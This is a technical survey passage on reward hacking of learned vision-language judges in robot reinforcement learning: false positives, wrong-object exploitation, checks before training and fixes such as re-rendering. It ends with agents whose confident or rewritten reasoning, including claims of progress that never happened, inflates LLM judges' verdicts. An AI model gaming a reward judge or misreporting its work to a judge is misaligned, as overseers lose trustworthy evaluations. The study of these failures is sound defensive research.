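The way the researchers chose which policies to grade makes judge error a little more likely. For each pose, they graded the saved version of the policy that had earned the highest CLIP reward across four training runs, and for crossed arms none of the behaviour was right. Someone could find out whether the judge or the training algorithm was at fault by setting the humanoid's joints by hand so that its arms are crossed, then comparing the CLIP score of that image with the scores the policy earned. The judge was at fault if the policy's images scored as high as the hand-posed one. If they scored lower, the reward favoured the correct pose and the algorithm failed to reach it.

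Rocamonde and colleagues do have clean evidence that the judge limited the result for another pose, kneeling. The policy learned to kneel in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic colours on the body and background, and 100% with those colours and a better camera position. The body and physics were the same each time, so the difference came from how CLIP scored the images.

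The size of the model mattered even more. Three smaller versions of CLIP produced no successful kneeling at all, while the largest produced 100%, in two training runs. Yet on labelled images the improvement was gradual. The researchers measured it with a distance between reward functions, which for a task of this kind is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and a human's label of each image as kneeling or not. This distance shrank steadily as the models grew, with nothing to mark the point at which training would begin to work. The correlation that Lee and colleagues found between accuracy on recordings and success in training could conceal a jump like this one. The images also came from a policy trained on the largest CLIP, so they would not include whatever odd postures the smaller models had taught their own policies.

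### A nut that never reaches the peg

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct case of the judge's rewards diverging from the true outcome. The task, Assemble-Nut, requires a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available VLM. It received the task description and five frames from the episode so far, and answered 1 for done or 0 for not done. For this experiment, it gave a verdict at every time step, and each 1 was a reward.

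The optimiser was imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning, which first trains one policy to copy demonstrations, then a second by trial and error. At each step it takes whichever policy's proposed action has the higher estimated future reward. Over five training runs, the reward from the judge rose while the true reward stayed at zero. In a sample episode, the judge returned 1 before the nut was on the peg.

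Baumli and colleagues' criterion for reward hacking is a falling true reward, but in Assemble-Nut the true reward started at zero and could not fall. The policy still exploited the judge, since training made the judge's false positives more frequent. Baumli and colleagues also ended each episode at the first positive verdict, whereas the policy in Assemble-Nut could collect a reward at every step while it stayed in a position that produced a false positive.

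Gumbsch and colleagues measured the judge's error rates on clips cut from three demonstrations. The judge accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but only 0.6% of those in which the nut was on the peg. A policy that finished the task would therefore have received almost no reward for doing so, and less per step than one that lingered in the earlier stages. The run shows that the policy exploited the judge, but not how much harm the false positives did, because the judge also missed nearly every success.

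### Rewriting the question

Gumbsch and colleagues respond by changing the judge's instruction and leaving the model alone. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs three demonstrations in simulation, or ten on the real robot, with a label at every step for whether the task is done. It works as follows:

1. Cut each demonstration of $T$ steps into $T$ clips, all starting at the beginning and each one step longer than the last. Most of them end before the task is done and serve as failures.
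2. Give a second VLM the current instruction, the judge's error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong, and ask it for a better instruction.
3. Run the judge on all the clips with the new instruction, and keep the instruction if its score improves.
4. Repeat this 100 times, in ten separate searches, and use the best instruction found.

The score is $\mathrm{TNR} + 0.01 \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$, where TNR is the share of failures the judge rejects and TPR is the true positive rate. One percentage point of false positives therefore lowers the score as much as a perfect true positive rate raises it. An instruction that makes the judge always answer 0 scores 1.00, just below the maximum of 1.01, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely moves on to another, which is why there are ten searches. Each takes between one and a half and four hours, and all of them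 finish before policy training starts.

Gumbsch and colleagues report the judge's rates before and after the search for four tasks:

| Task | Failures accepted, before | Failures accepted, after | Successes accepted, before | Successes accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
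| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

The zeros are less reassuring than they look because the search chose its instruction using these same clips. Every failure clip is also the early part of a demonstration that later succeeds, so none shows a mistake that a policy in training might make but an expert would not, such as pressing a nut against the side of the peg.

Some of the instructions seem to be fitted narrowly to the demonstrations. The one for Assemble-Nut is sensible. It describes the nut and the peg and requires that there be no visible gap between them. For a task in which the robot pushes a mug under a coffee machine, the new instruction also requires a green dot near the spout, apparently a marker that the simulator draws. For a task in which the robot closes a box with its cover, one search produced an instruction that doesn't mention the cover. It accepts any image in which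 the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top. These features presumably coincided with success in the demonstrations, but an open box held in the air might also satisfy the last instruction.

The new instructions nevertheless worked well in training. In the main experiments, the judge gave a single verdict at the end of each episode. The researchers also stopped the simulator from ending episodes on success, because an early ending would have revealed success to the policy regardless of the judge's verdict. Rocamonde and colleagues had taken the same precaution in a pole-balancing task, where episodes normally end when the pole falls, so any positive reward per step teaches balancing.

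Across four tasks, with ten training runs each, Demo2Reward raised the success rate by up to 40% (apparently percentage points) compared with using the same judge and its original instruction. Policies trained on the true reward peaked at around 60% to 80% success, and Demo2Reward came close to them on the mug task. Policies trained on RoboReward's scores solved none of the four tasks. The box instruction that omitted the cover led to about the same success as two others. Perhaps the policy never discovered the open box in the air, because the algorithm starts from demonstrations and keeps proposing actions from a policy that imitates them.

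On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, policies trained with Demo2Reward matched those trained with a hand-written success test after about 100 episodes, and had a success rate 20% higher than those trained with the original instruction. This result comes from one task and three training runs. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that Demo2Reward's instruction may overfit the demonstrations if the visual conditions change before training.

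A reward machine needs a label at every step, as in the run where the nut never reached the peg. With a single verdict at the end, the policy has only one chance per episode to exploit an error, and it must be in a position that fools the judge at that moment. Demo2Reward's gains were obtained with a single final verdict, so they may not be as large when every step is labeled.

### Why a false yes usually costs more than a false no

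The scoring rule in Demo2Reward treats false positives as far worse than false negatives. Suppose that a policy can finish a task in $n$ steps, after which the judge accepts the result with probability $a$, or can reach a deceptive position in $m$ steps, which the judge accepts with probability $b$. If the first acceptance pays 1 and ends the episode, the deception is worth more whenever

$$b\,\gamma^{m} > a\,\gamma^{n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{b}{a} > \gamma^{\,n-m}.$$

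With a discount factor of 0.99, if the task takes 50 steps to finish and the judge can be fooled in 10, a trick that works more than about 67% of the time earns more on average than honest work that the judge always accepts, because the trick is quicker. Each reward then makes the policy more likely to repeat the trick. False negatives don't reinforce a behavior in this way. If the judge misses successes at random, all honest ways of doing the task lose the same fraction of their reward, so the best one still earns the most.

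But the inequality contains both error rates. If the judge accepts only 15% of real successes, roughly the figure for Assemble-Nut after the search, a trick has to work just 10% of the time to be worth more than doing the task. A designer who reduces false positives by making the judge very strict therefore has to remove almost all of them, because the strictness makes each remaining one worth more relative to doing the task.

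Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested the asymmetry with simulated errors in the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an old platform game in which the player must fetch a key and leave through a door. A program with access to the game's coordinates stood in for the judge and rewarded the agent for reaching a series of places on the way. They trained the agent with PPO, a widely used algorithm, and added a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The learning score below is higher when the agent learns to reach the exit sooner, and all figures are averages of five runs.

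| Reward added to the exploration bonus | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct, in the prescribed order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards for merely coming near each place, in order | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Correct for each place, but in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Agents rewarded for coming close did worse than agents trained without a judge. Huang and colleagues treat training without a judge as the extreme case of false negatives, in which every success goes unrewarded. On that reading, false positives did more damage than losing the signal completely. Agents given false rewards kept returning to dead ends such as falls from a cliff.

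That conclusion depends on the exploration bonus. Without it, PPO never reached the exit, but adding the correct rewards made it reach the exit 100% of the time, so losing every reward to false negatives would have made it fail every time. A missed success does little harm only when the agent has something else to learn from, such as an exploration bonus or demonstrations to imitate.

The last row is directly relevant to reward machines. Each reward in it is individually correct, because the agent really is at the right place. The only flaw is that the rewards ignore the order of the instructions, and success falls from 100% to 16.7%. The agent fixated on the final instruction, to walk left to the door, and did not get the key. A reward machine that rewards reaching the door only after the agent has the key would have withheld that reward.

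In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues either removed a percentage of the true rewards or added one-time rewards of 0.1, a tenth of a true reward, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards again did more harm. The comparison isn't quite even, because a game has far more irrelevant states than subgoals, so the same percentage produces many more false rewards than missing ones.

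They also offer a proof that treats the judge's reward as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from a state. If the estimate is never too high, a known bound limits how much the trained policy can lose. False negatives only lower the estimate, so the bound still holds, but a single false positive can break it. This is a reason for caution, but losing the bound doesn't mean the policy will do worse, and the proof doesn't show how much damage a given false positive will do.

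The results from Demo2Reward allow a partial check with a real VLM. On PickPlace-Can, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to zero but made the judge miss almost a third of the successes, and the policies improved. On NutAssembly-Square, it removed a false positive rate of 1.4% along with most of the judge's correct acceptances, and the policies again improved. Both results support Huang and colleagues. Stick-Pull points the other way. The original judge made no false positives on the clips because it never accepted anything, and the new instruction enabled it to recognise success. None of these is a controlled test, because a new instruction changes many things about a judge at once. Together they suggest that false positives are the worse error in a judge that already recognises a fair share of successes, but that a judge that recognises none has to be fixed first.

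### Paying less for verdicts that come too often

Huang and colleagues designed a reward to limit the damage. Their judges were versions of CLIP, fine-tuned on each game, that measured how closely the agent's actions matched a written instruction. Such scores depend more on shared words than on outcomes, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" score as similar although they lead to different states. The scores also change little when steps are missing or out of order.

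Their reward, BiMI, has two parts. The first is a cutoff $\hat q$, set so that about 90% of known successes score above it. A score above the cutoff earns a reward once, where earlier methods went on paying small amounts. The second part subtracts a penalty for frequency:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,\text{score} \ge \hat q\,] - p(l),\ 0\big).$$

Here $p(l)$ is the share of all positive verdicts that went to instruction $l$ under the previous version of the policy. Suppose the judge found three instructions fulfilled in 30%, 5% and 5% of steps. Their shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the reward for a positive verdict is 0.25 on the first instruction and 0.875 on either of the others. If a policy learns to trigger the same verdict over and over, the reward for that verdict shrinks.

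The penalty counters exploitation without access to ground truth, but its formula makes it fail in some cases. If the policy triggers false verdicts on all instructions equally often, the shares stay the same and the rewards don't shrink. With only one instruction, its share is 1 and the reward is always zero. The penalty also reduces the reward for repetition that the task requires. In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent has to eat and drink repeatedly, the cutoff alone raised the score of one judge from 9.4 to 10.7, and adding the penalty lowered it to 7.95.

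Huang and colleagues mostly compare BiMI with the uncorrected judge, but a designer would also want to know whether the corrected judge is better than no judge at all. The scores below combine the success rates on all the subtasks of a game. They are for the judge that looks at single frames, and every row includes the same exploration bonus, DEIR.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
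|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With the uncorrected judge | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| With the judge and BiMI | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, a maze game with abstract shapes, the uncorrected judge greatly worsened the agent's performance. BiMI reversed the damage, but the agent then did barely better than with no judge. Montezuma's Revenge was the only game where the judge clearly helped. In Crafter, the agent did far worse with even the corrected judge than with none, though this was partly due to the instructions. They were a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond that didn't account for zombie attacks, and following them made it harder for the agent to stay alive.

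These agents worked through a list of instructions, so this experiment is closer to a reward machine than the others are. A pointer marks the current instruction, much as a reward machine's state does. In the older methods, the pointer advances once the rewards for that instruction add up to 2. If a judge gave 0.3 to every frame of an agent standing still, the pointer would advance after seven steps with nothing done. Under BiMI, it advances on the first score above the cutoff, so small scores no longer add up to move it, but a single false positive does. The scores in the table combine the effects of two harms, undeserved reward and moving to the next instruction too early. Measuring how much each contributes would require an experiment that varies them separately.

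## Robots rewarded for acting on the wrong object

In the clearest cases so far, the policies that exploited the judge also failed at the task. The nut never reached its peg, and the gripper seldom reached its target, so anyone measuring true success would have noticed. But a policy can also improve at its task while it learns to exploit the judge, and the rising success rate then hides the exploitation. This has happened with robots that performed the right action on the wrong object, such as opening one drawer when the instruction named another.

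### RoboReward's false positives on a real robot

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) includes an early report of the error. Robometer is a judge built on a VLM with 4 billion parameters and trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people. For each frame of a video, it estimates progress and the probability that the task is done. It was also trained to pick the better of two videos for an instruction. In some pairs, one video showed competent performance of a different task, and the correct progress score for that video was zero.

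Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward, the judge from Lee and colleagues, on a real robot arm that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The judge supplied the reward and ended the episode when it detected success. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 after the robot had handled an object other than the bowl. Of its 51 positive verdicts during training, 45 were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right. The success rate still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, but it reached 85% with Robometer. The verdict counts are totals for all of training, so they don't show whether false positives became more frequent.

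In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The judge's verdict moved the robot from the first stage to the second, much as in a reward machine. Before the judge's progress score was added, the reward was -2 per time step in the first stage and -1 in the second, so reaching the second stage improved the reward even if the lid never went on. The original policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot. RoboReward often gave this 5 out of 5, and the robot went on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer as the judge, the success rate reached 70%. A false positive both improved the reward and advanced the stage, and Liang and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

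### The drawer above the right one

Robometer made no false positives in the bowl task, which makes it a good judge to test further. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on Robometer's verdicts in a simulator and measured outcomes from the objects' positions, which the judge never received.

In the drawer task, the instruction is "open the middle drawer", and the upper drawer is already partly open. An episode is a success if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If it doesn't, and the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the episode is a wrong-object failure. All remaining episodes are classed as "other failures", and in most of these the robot makes little progress on anything.

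The robot used a diffusion policy, which produces a short sequence of movements by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in several steps. It had learned from demonstrations, without any judge. In 512 test episodes, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and failed by acting on the wrong object 14.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. The policy received one reward at the end of each episode, equal to the success probability that Robometer gave after seeing eight frames. For the control, they changed only the reward, basing it on how far the middle drawer had really opened.

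| Reward during training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The figures average five training runs each for Robometer and the true reward, and three for RoboReward. Training with Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training with the true reward (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). The smallest increase in any of the five Robometer runs was 9.2 points, while the largest in any true-reward run was 4.1. Three more runs with each reward gave the same pattern. The policies trained with the true reward improved at least as much at the task, so improvement alone cannot explain the increase in these failures. Both groups of policies also moved about equally far from the original policy, so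 the difference did not arise because Robometer changed the policy more.

The success rate overstates how much the policies trained on Robometer improved, because it counts episodes in which the robot opens both drawers as successes. Over all eight Robometer runs, such episodes made up about half of the gain in success. Successes in which the upper drawer stayed roughly where it was rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points under the true reward.

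Luo and colleagues compared the same test episodes before and after training to find out where the wrong-object failures came from. They used a second drawer layout and started from a policy that had already had some training on learned judges. Most of the new wrong-object failures came from episodes that had previously failed in other ways. Over five runs, training turned 302 other failures into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures turned into successes.

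The behaviour carried over to a physical robot. Using a Franka Research 3 arm and a cabinet built to match the simulated one, Luo and colleagues compared the original policy with a group of three policies trained on Robometer and a group of three trained on the true reward, running 120 trials per group. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the original policy to 24.2% with the Robometer policies, but only to 10.0% with the true-reward policies. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with the Robometer policies and 20.0% with the true-reward policies. The gap in wrong-object failures has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 percentage points. All training took place in simulation, so training on a real robot remains untested.

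### When the judge has to say yes

Liang and colleagues' own training recipe counts an episode as a success, and ends it, once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this test to 4,464 drawer episodes. It passed 89% of wrong-object failures, 73% of successes and 1.6% of other failures. Wrong-object failures also passed earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Because the recipe penalizes every step, wrong-drawer episodes passed more often and with a smaller total penalty than successes did.

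These episodes came from a simpler experiment, in which the diffusion policy stayed fixed and training could only choose among 24 sequences of starting noise. If the acceptance rates were the same for the fully trained policies, the judge's false positive rate would have been about 17% before training, 32% after training on Robometer and 22% after training on the true reward, which served as the control. The control's rate rises by 5 points because a better policy makes fewer of the fruitless attempts that the judge easily rejects. The other 10 points of the increase after training on Robometer are attributable to the judge's reward.

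Luo and colleagues also trained three policies on the return this recipe would give. Success rose by 5.7 points, but wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points, so replacing the single final score with a penalty per step, progress scores and a success test did not remove the problem.

### What overall accuracy conceals

A researcher who checked Robometer before training would probably have approved it. On the original policy's episodes, its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a common measure for judges that return scores, was 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every success outscores every failure, and random scores would give 0.5.

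Now split the failures. Let $S$ be the successes, $W$ the wrong-object failures, $N$ the other failures and $F$ all failures together. A randomly chosen failure belongs to $W$ with probability $\lambda = |W|/(|W|+|N|)$, so

$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N},$$

where $A_{S,W}$ is the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.17. Robometer scored 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, barely better than chance, and $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$.

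Because $\lambda$ is small, the overall AUROC hardly depends on wrong-object failures. It would still have been 0.76 if the judge had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. Something similar happened in the second drawer layout, where the judge usually scored wrong-drawer episodes above successes. Over 20,992 episodes from original and trained policies, the AUROC was 0.372 between successes and wrong-object failures, but 0.813 overall. Of the 16 highest-scoring episodes, 13 were wrong-object failures.

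Luo and colleagues found the source of the error by scoring the same videos again with different instructions:

| Instruction given to Robometer | Mean score when the middle drawer opened | Mean score for wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The scores fell sharply when the instruction named a different action, but opening the other drawer scored no higher when the instruction named that drawer. Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward made the same mistake. Both models were trained on data that included mismatched instructions, but the mismatches in such data may seldom involve the same action on a neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples that do.

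### How training redistributes the outcomes

Explaining why wrong-object failures and successes both became more common requires a formula for how training changes a mixture of behaviours. Poor ranking of the failures against the successes does not explain it by itself.

Many training methods try to raise the reward without letting the policy drift too far from where it started. Write $\tau$ for a whole episode, $r(\tau)$ for its total reward, $\pi_0(\tau)$ for the probability of the episode under the original policy and $\pi(\tau)$ for its probability under the new one. The distance between the two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))]$, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. KL-regularised training maximizes

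$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(\tau)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the original. To find the maximum, define a reweighted version of the original policy,

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(\tau) = \beta \log(\pi_\beta(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

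$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi_\beta$. The best policy is therefore the original one with each episode's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) presents this result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole sequences of states.

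Adding up the episodes with the same outcome $c$ gives the outcome's new share,

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

If $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, and the share becomes

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right).$$

Under such weak optimization, an outcome grows exactly when its average reward is above the average for all episodes. On the original policy's drawer episodes, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. With $\beta = 2$, the approximation gives:

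| Outcome | Share before | Mean score minus 0.32 | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | +0.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | +0.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | −0.14 | 64.0% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while fruitless attempts become rarer. Wrong-object failures don't need to outscore successes for this to happen, and would still become more common if their mean score were 0.40. A judge can therefore rank successes first and still reward a policy for opening the wrong drawer, as long as most of the policy's attempts score low.

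*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines a related condition for chatbots that learn to agree with their users and shows how it can mislead. As $\beta$ shrinks, rare high scores increasingly dominate the exponential average. Suppose one outcome always scores 0.5 and another scores 1 in one case out of a hundred and 0 otherwise. The first has a much higher mean, but the second gains more once $1/\beta$ exceeds about 9.2.

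In the experiment with 24 noise sequences, strong optimization reversed the gains in success. In two of the runs, training concentrated on the sequences that Robometer scored highest. Out of 64 episodes, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. Measuring the true success rate would have revealed the problem in both runs.

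The formula is exact for an optimizer that can choose freely among existing behaviours, but PPO on a full diffusion policy can also create new ones. To see how much this matters, Luo and colleagues reweighted the original drawer episodes until their mean score had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases in the eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the formula got the direction right but understated the size. For the true reward, it predicted a 2.5-point fall in wrong-object failures, but the runs showed a 1.9-point rise, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

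The experiment with fixed noise sequences is a fairer test of the formula. It covered the drawer task and a stacking task, with Robometer and an image-text similarity model as judges. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of its 20 training runs. The formula gives a prediction for 26 combinations of run and test condition, and across these the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

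### A check before training, and two cubes

The averages in the formula come from the original policy, so a researcher can calculate them before any training. Luo and colleagues propose this check:

1. Run the original policy on the test episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or an other failure.
3. Score the episodes with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with.

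Wrong-object failures "compete with" the behaviour they would displace if they became more common. In the drawer task, they could displace any other episode, so the comparison is with the overall mean. In the stacking task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The original policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Such a policy can stack the decoy more often only by stacking the target less often, so the comparison is between stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

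Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions. With a decoy almost the same red as the target, position mattered more to the score than which cube the robot had stacked. Luo and colleagues made their predictions for three arrangements before training on each:

| Position of target | Decoy | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Predicted increase in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
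|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

In the third arrangement, half the episodes had a blue decoy, which Robometer scored at only 0.17 when the robot stacked it from the second position. The policy chose the same position for both decoys, and the low scores for blue were enough to make it choose the target. Training on the true reward eliminated decoy stacks in all three arrangements, so the judge caused the whole increase in decoy stacks in the first.

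The stacking results are the strongest evidence for the explanation, because swapping two cubes determined whether the policy exploited the judge. They also show a weakness in the check. In all three arrangements, the decoy stacks scored above the overall mean, which was between 0.30 and 0.34, so a researcher applying the drawer rule would have predicted an increase each time and been wrong twice. Using the check correctly requires knowing which behaviours the policy will trade off against each other, which may not be obvious on a new task.

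The check requires running the original policy for only 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. If no simulator can label the outcomes, a person can label them from video. Luo and colleagues scored the 120 real-robot trials of the original policy this way. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and all trials 0.10, so the check would have rejected Robometer on real images too. But someone has to think of a failure before they can label it, and the check can't cover outcomes that the original policy never produces.

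### Putting the other objects back

One remedy for a judge that rewards movement of the wrong object is to hide that movement. After each episode, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state at the eight moments to be shown to the judge. They returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again, and gave them to Robometer with the same instruction. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, for example, the new images showed that drawer back in its starting position with the robot's hand in front of it.

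In the drawer task, the mean score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes stayed at 0.61. Because the mean for wrong-object failures was now below the overall mean of 0.27, the check predicted no increase in these failures. When three policies were trained on this re-rendered reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as under the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, these policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate of the policies trained on the original scores.

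Luo and colleagues tested two alternatives. The first rendered the images again without moving anything back, and the problem remained, so the fix depends on the reset. The second gave no reward whenever another object had moved more than 1 mm. It failed because the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of the original policy's 88 successes. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

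The re-rendered reward needs no outcome labels, but it requires a simulator that can move objects and redraw the scene, and it requires knowing which simulated object the instruction means. Once that object is known, a few lines of code could often measure the drawer's opening directly, so the method is most useful where the right object is easy to identify but success is hard to define in code. Policies trained in simulation can run on a real robot, as in the Franka trials, but camera images from training on a real robot cannot be reset in this way. Some tasks also require moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box standing in front of the drawer. Putting the box back after the drawer opens would produce an image of an impossible scene.

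Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, including the two tests of the re-rendered reward. It predicted an increase in wrong-object failures in five and no increase in four, and all nine predictions were right. They made seven of the predictions before training and the other two, for the original Robometer results on the two drawer layouts, afterwards. The nine correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because eight of the cases use Robometer's outputs in some form and all of them come from two tasks. In both tasks the original policy already acted on the wrong object in 14% to 20% of episodes, and half of the stacking demonstrations had shown the decoy going onto the block. Training therefore had more wrong-object failures to amplify than it would with a policy that almost never touches the wrong object.

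### A proposition that names an object

Luo and colleagues used one judged goal at a time and no automaton, so any conclusion about reward machines from their work is an inference. The propositions in a reward machine often name objects. Suppose the drawer task introduced at the beginning involves a cabinet with several drawers, and its propositions are "the middle drawer is open", "the cube is in the middle drawer" and "the middle drawer is closed". If a judge hardly distinguishes one drawer from another, the robot can open the upper drawer, put the cube in it and close it, and receive a positive verdict at each stage.

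Requiring the steps in order offers little protection here, because a robot that does the whole task at the wrong drawer triggers the false labels in the right order and earns the full 1.5. In the reweighting formula with $\beta = 2$, that reward multiplies the episode's probability by about 2.1 relative to an episode that earns nothing, whereas the 0.2 for the first transition alone would multiply it by 1.1. If the formula carries over to reward machines, the later rewards strengthen the incentive to make the first mistake. A researcher applying the check to such a machine would therefore need to compare total rewards for whole episodes, since the score for one proposition leaves out the rewards the robot earns later at the wrong drawer.

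A later step can also limit the reward for opening the wrong drawer. If the robot had to take out an object that lies only in the middle drawer, a robot at the upper drawer would have nothing to take out. Unless the judge made a second, different mistake, the machine would stop there and the episode would earn only 0.2. The incentive to open the wrong drawer would then depend on how this compares with what the policy's other attempts earn.

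A machine that refers to several similar objects can advance wrongly if the judge confuses them. Robometer's mean score for videos of the middle drawer opening was above 0.6 whether the instruction named the middle drawer or the top one. With a threshold of 0.6, many of these videos would probably make both "the middle drawer is open" and "the top drawer is open" true. A machine that requires the robot to open first one drawer and then the other could then advance twice after a single opening. Designers can check for this before training by showing the judge the same recordings with the objects' names swapped and counting how often its verdict changes.

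## Judges that read the agent's text

When a software agent books a hotel room or answers a customer, it leaves a record of each step $i$, which usually contains an observation $o_i$ (such as a screenshot or the output of a tool), the agent's written reasoning $c_i$ (its chain of thought), and its action $a_i$. A language model can act as a judge by reading the task and this record and answering success or failure. Some judges also use a rubric, a list of requirements such as "the check-in date is 30 March" or "the price includes breakfast", and give a verdict on each one. Each rubric item is a proposition, so a reward machine could use the verdict on it as a label.

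A robot can mislead a camera-based judge only by changing what the camera records, as the gripper did when it stopped in front of its target. A software agent also writes part of the judge's input. The agent doesn't control how a website or program responds to its actions, but its reasoning reaches the judge exactly as written. If the judge accepts one record and rejects another that differs only in the agent's reasoning, one of the verdicts is wrong, because the actions and observations are the same in both.

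### The same work in different words

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) begins with a case study of two agents, both built on GPT-5 mini, that attempted 50 web tasks such as booking and shopping. The researchers told one agent to report problems plainly and the other to write confidently and treat problems as minor. The agents had nearly the same true success rate, but GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's rate by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 22.9 points, or about ten or eleven of the 50 tasks. Some of this overestimate may be leniency that the judges would also have shown towards a plain account, but both judges rated the confident agent well above the plain one.

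The instruction to write confidently may also have changed what the agent did. To rule this out, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite only the reasoning in 800 finished records, which covered 659 web tasks. Some rewrites changed the tone to make the agent seem more competent or careful. Others changed the content by claiming progress that had not occurred, blaming the website, or redefining the task to fit the work. Nine VLMs then judged the original and rewritten records. The true outcomes came from benchmark annotations or from GPT-5 labels, which the researchers had validated against human judgments.

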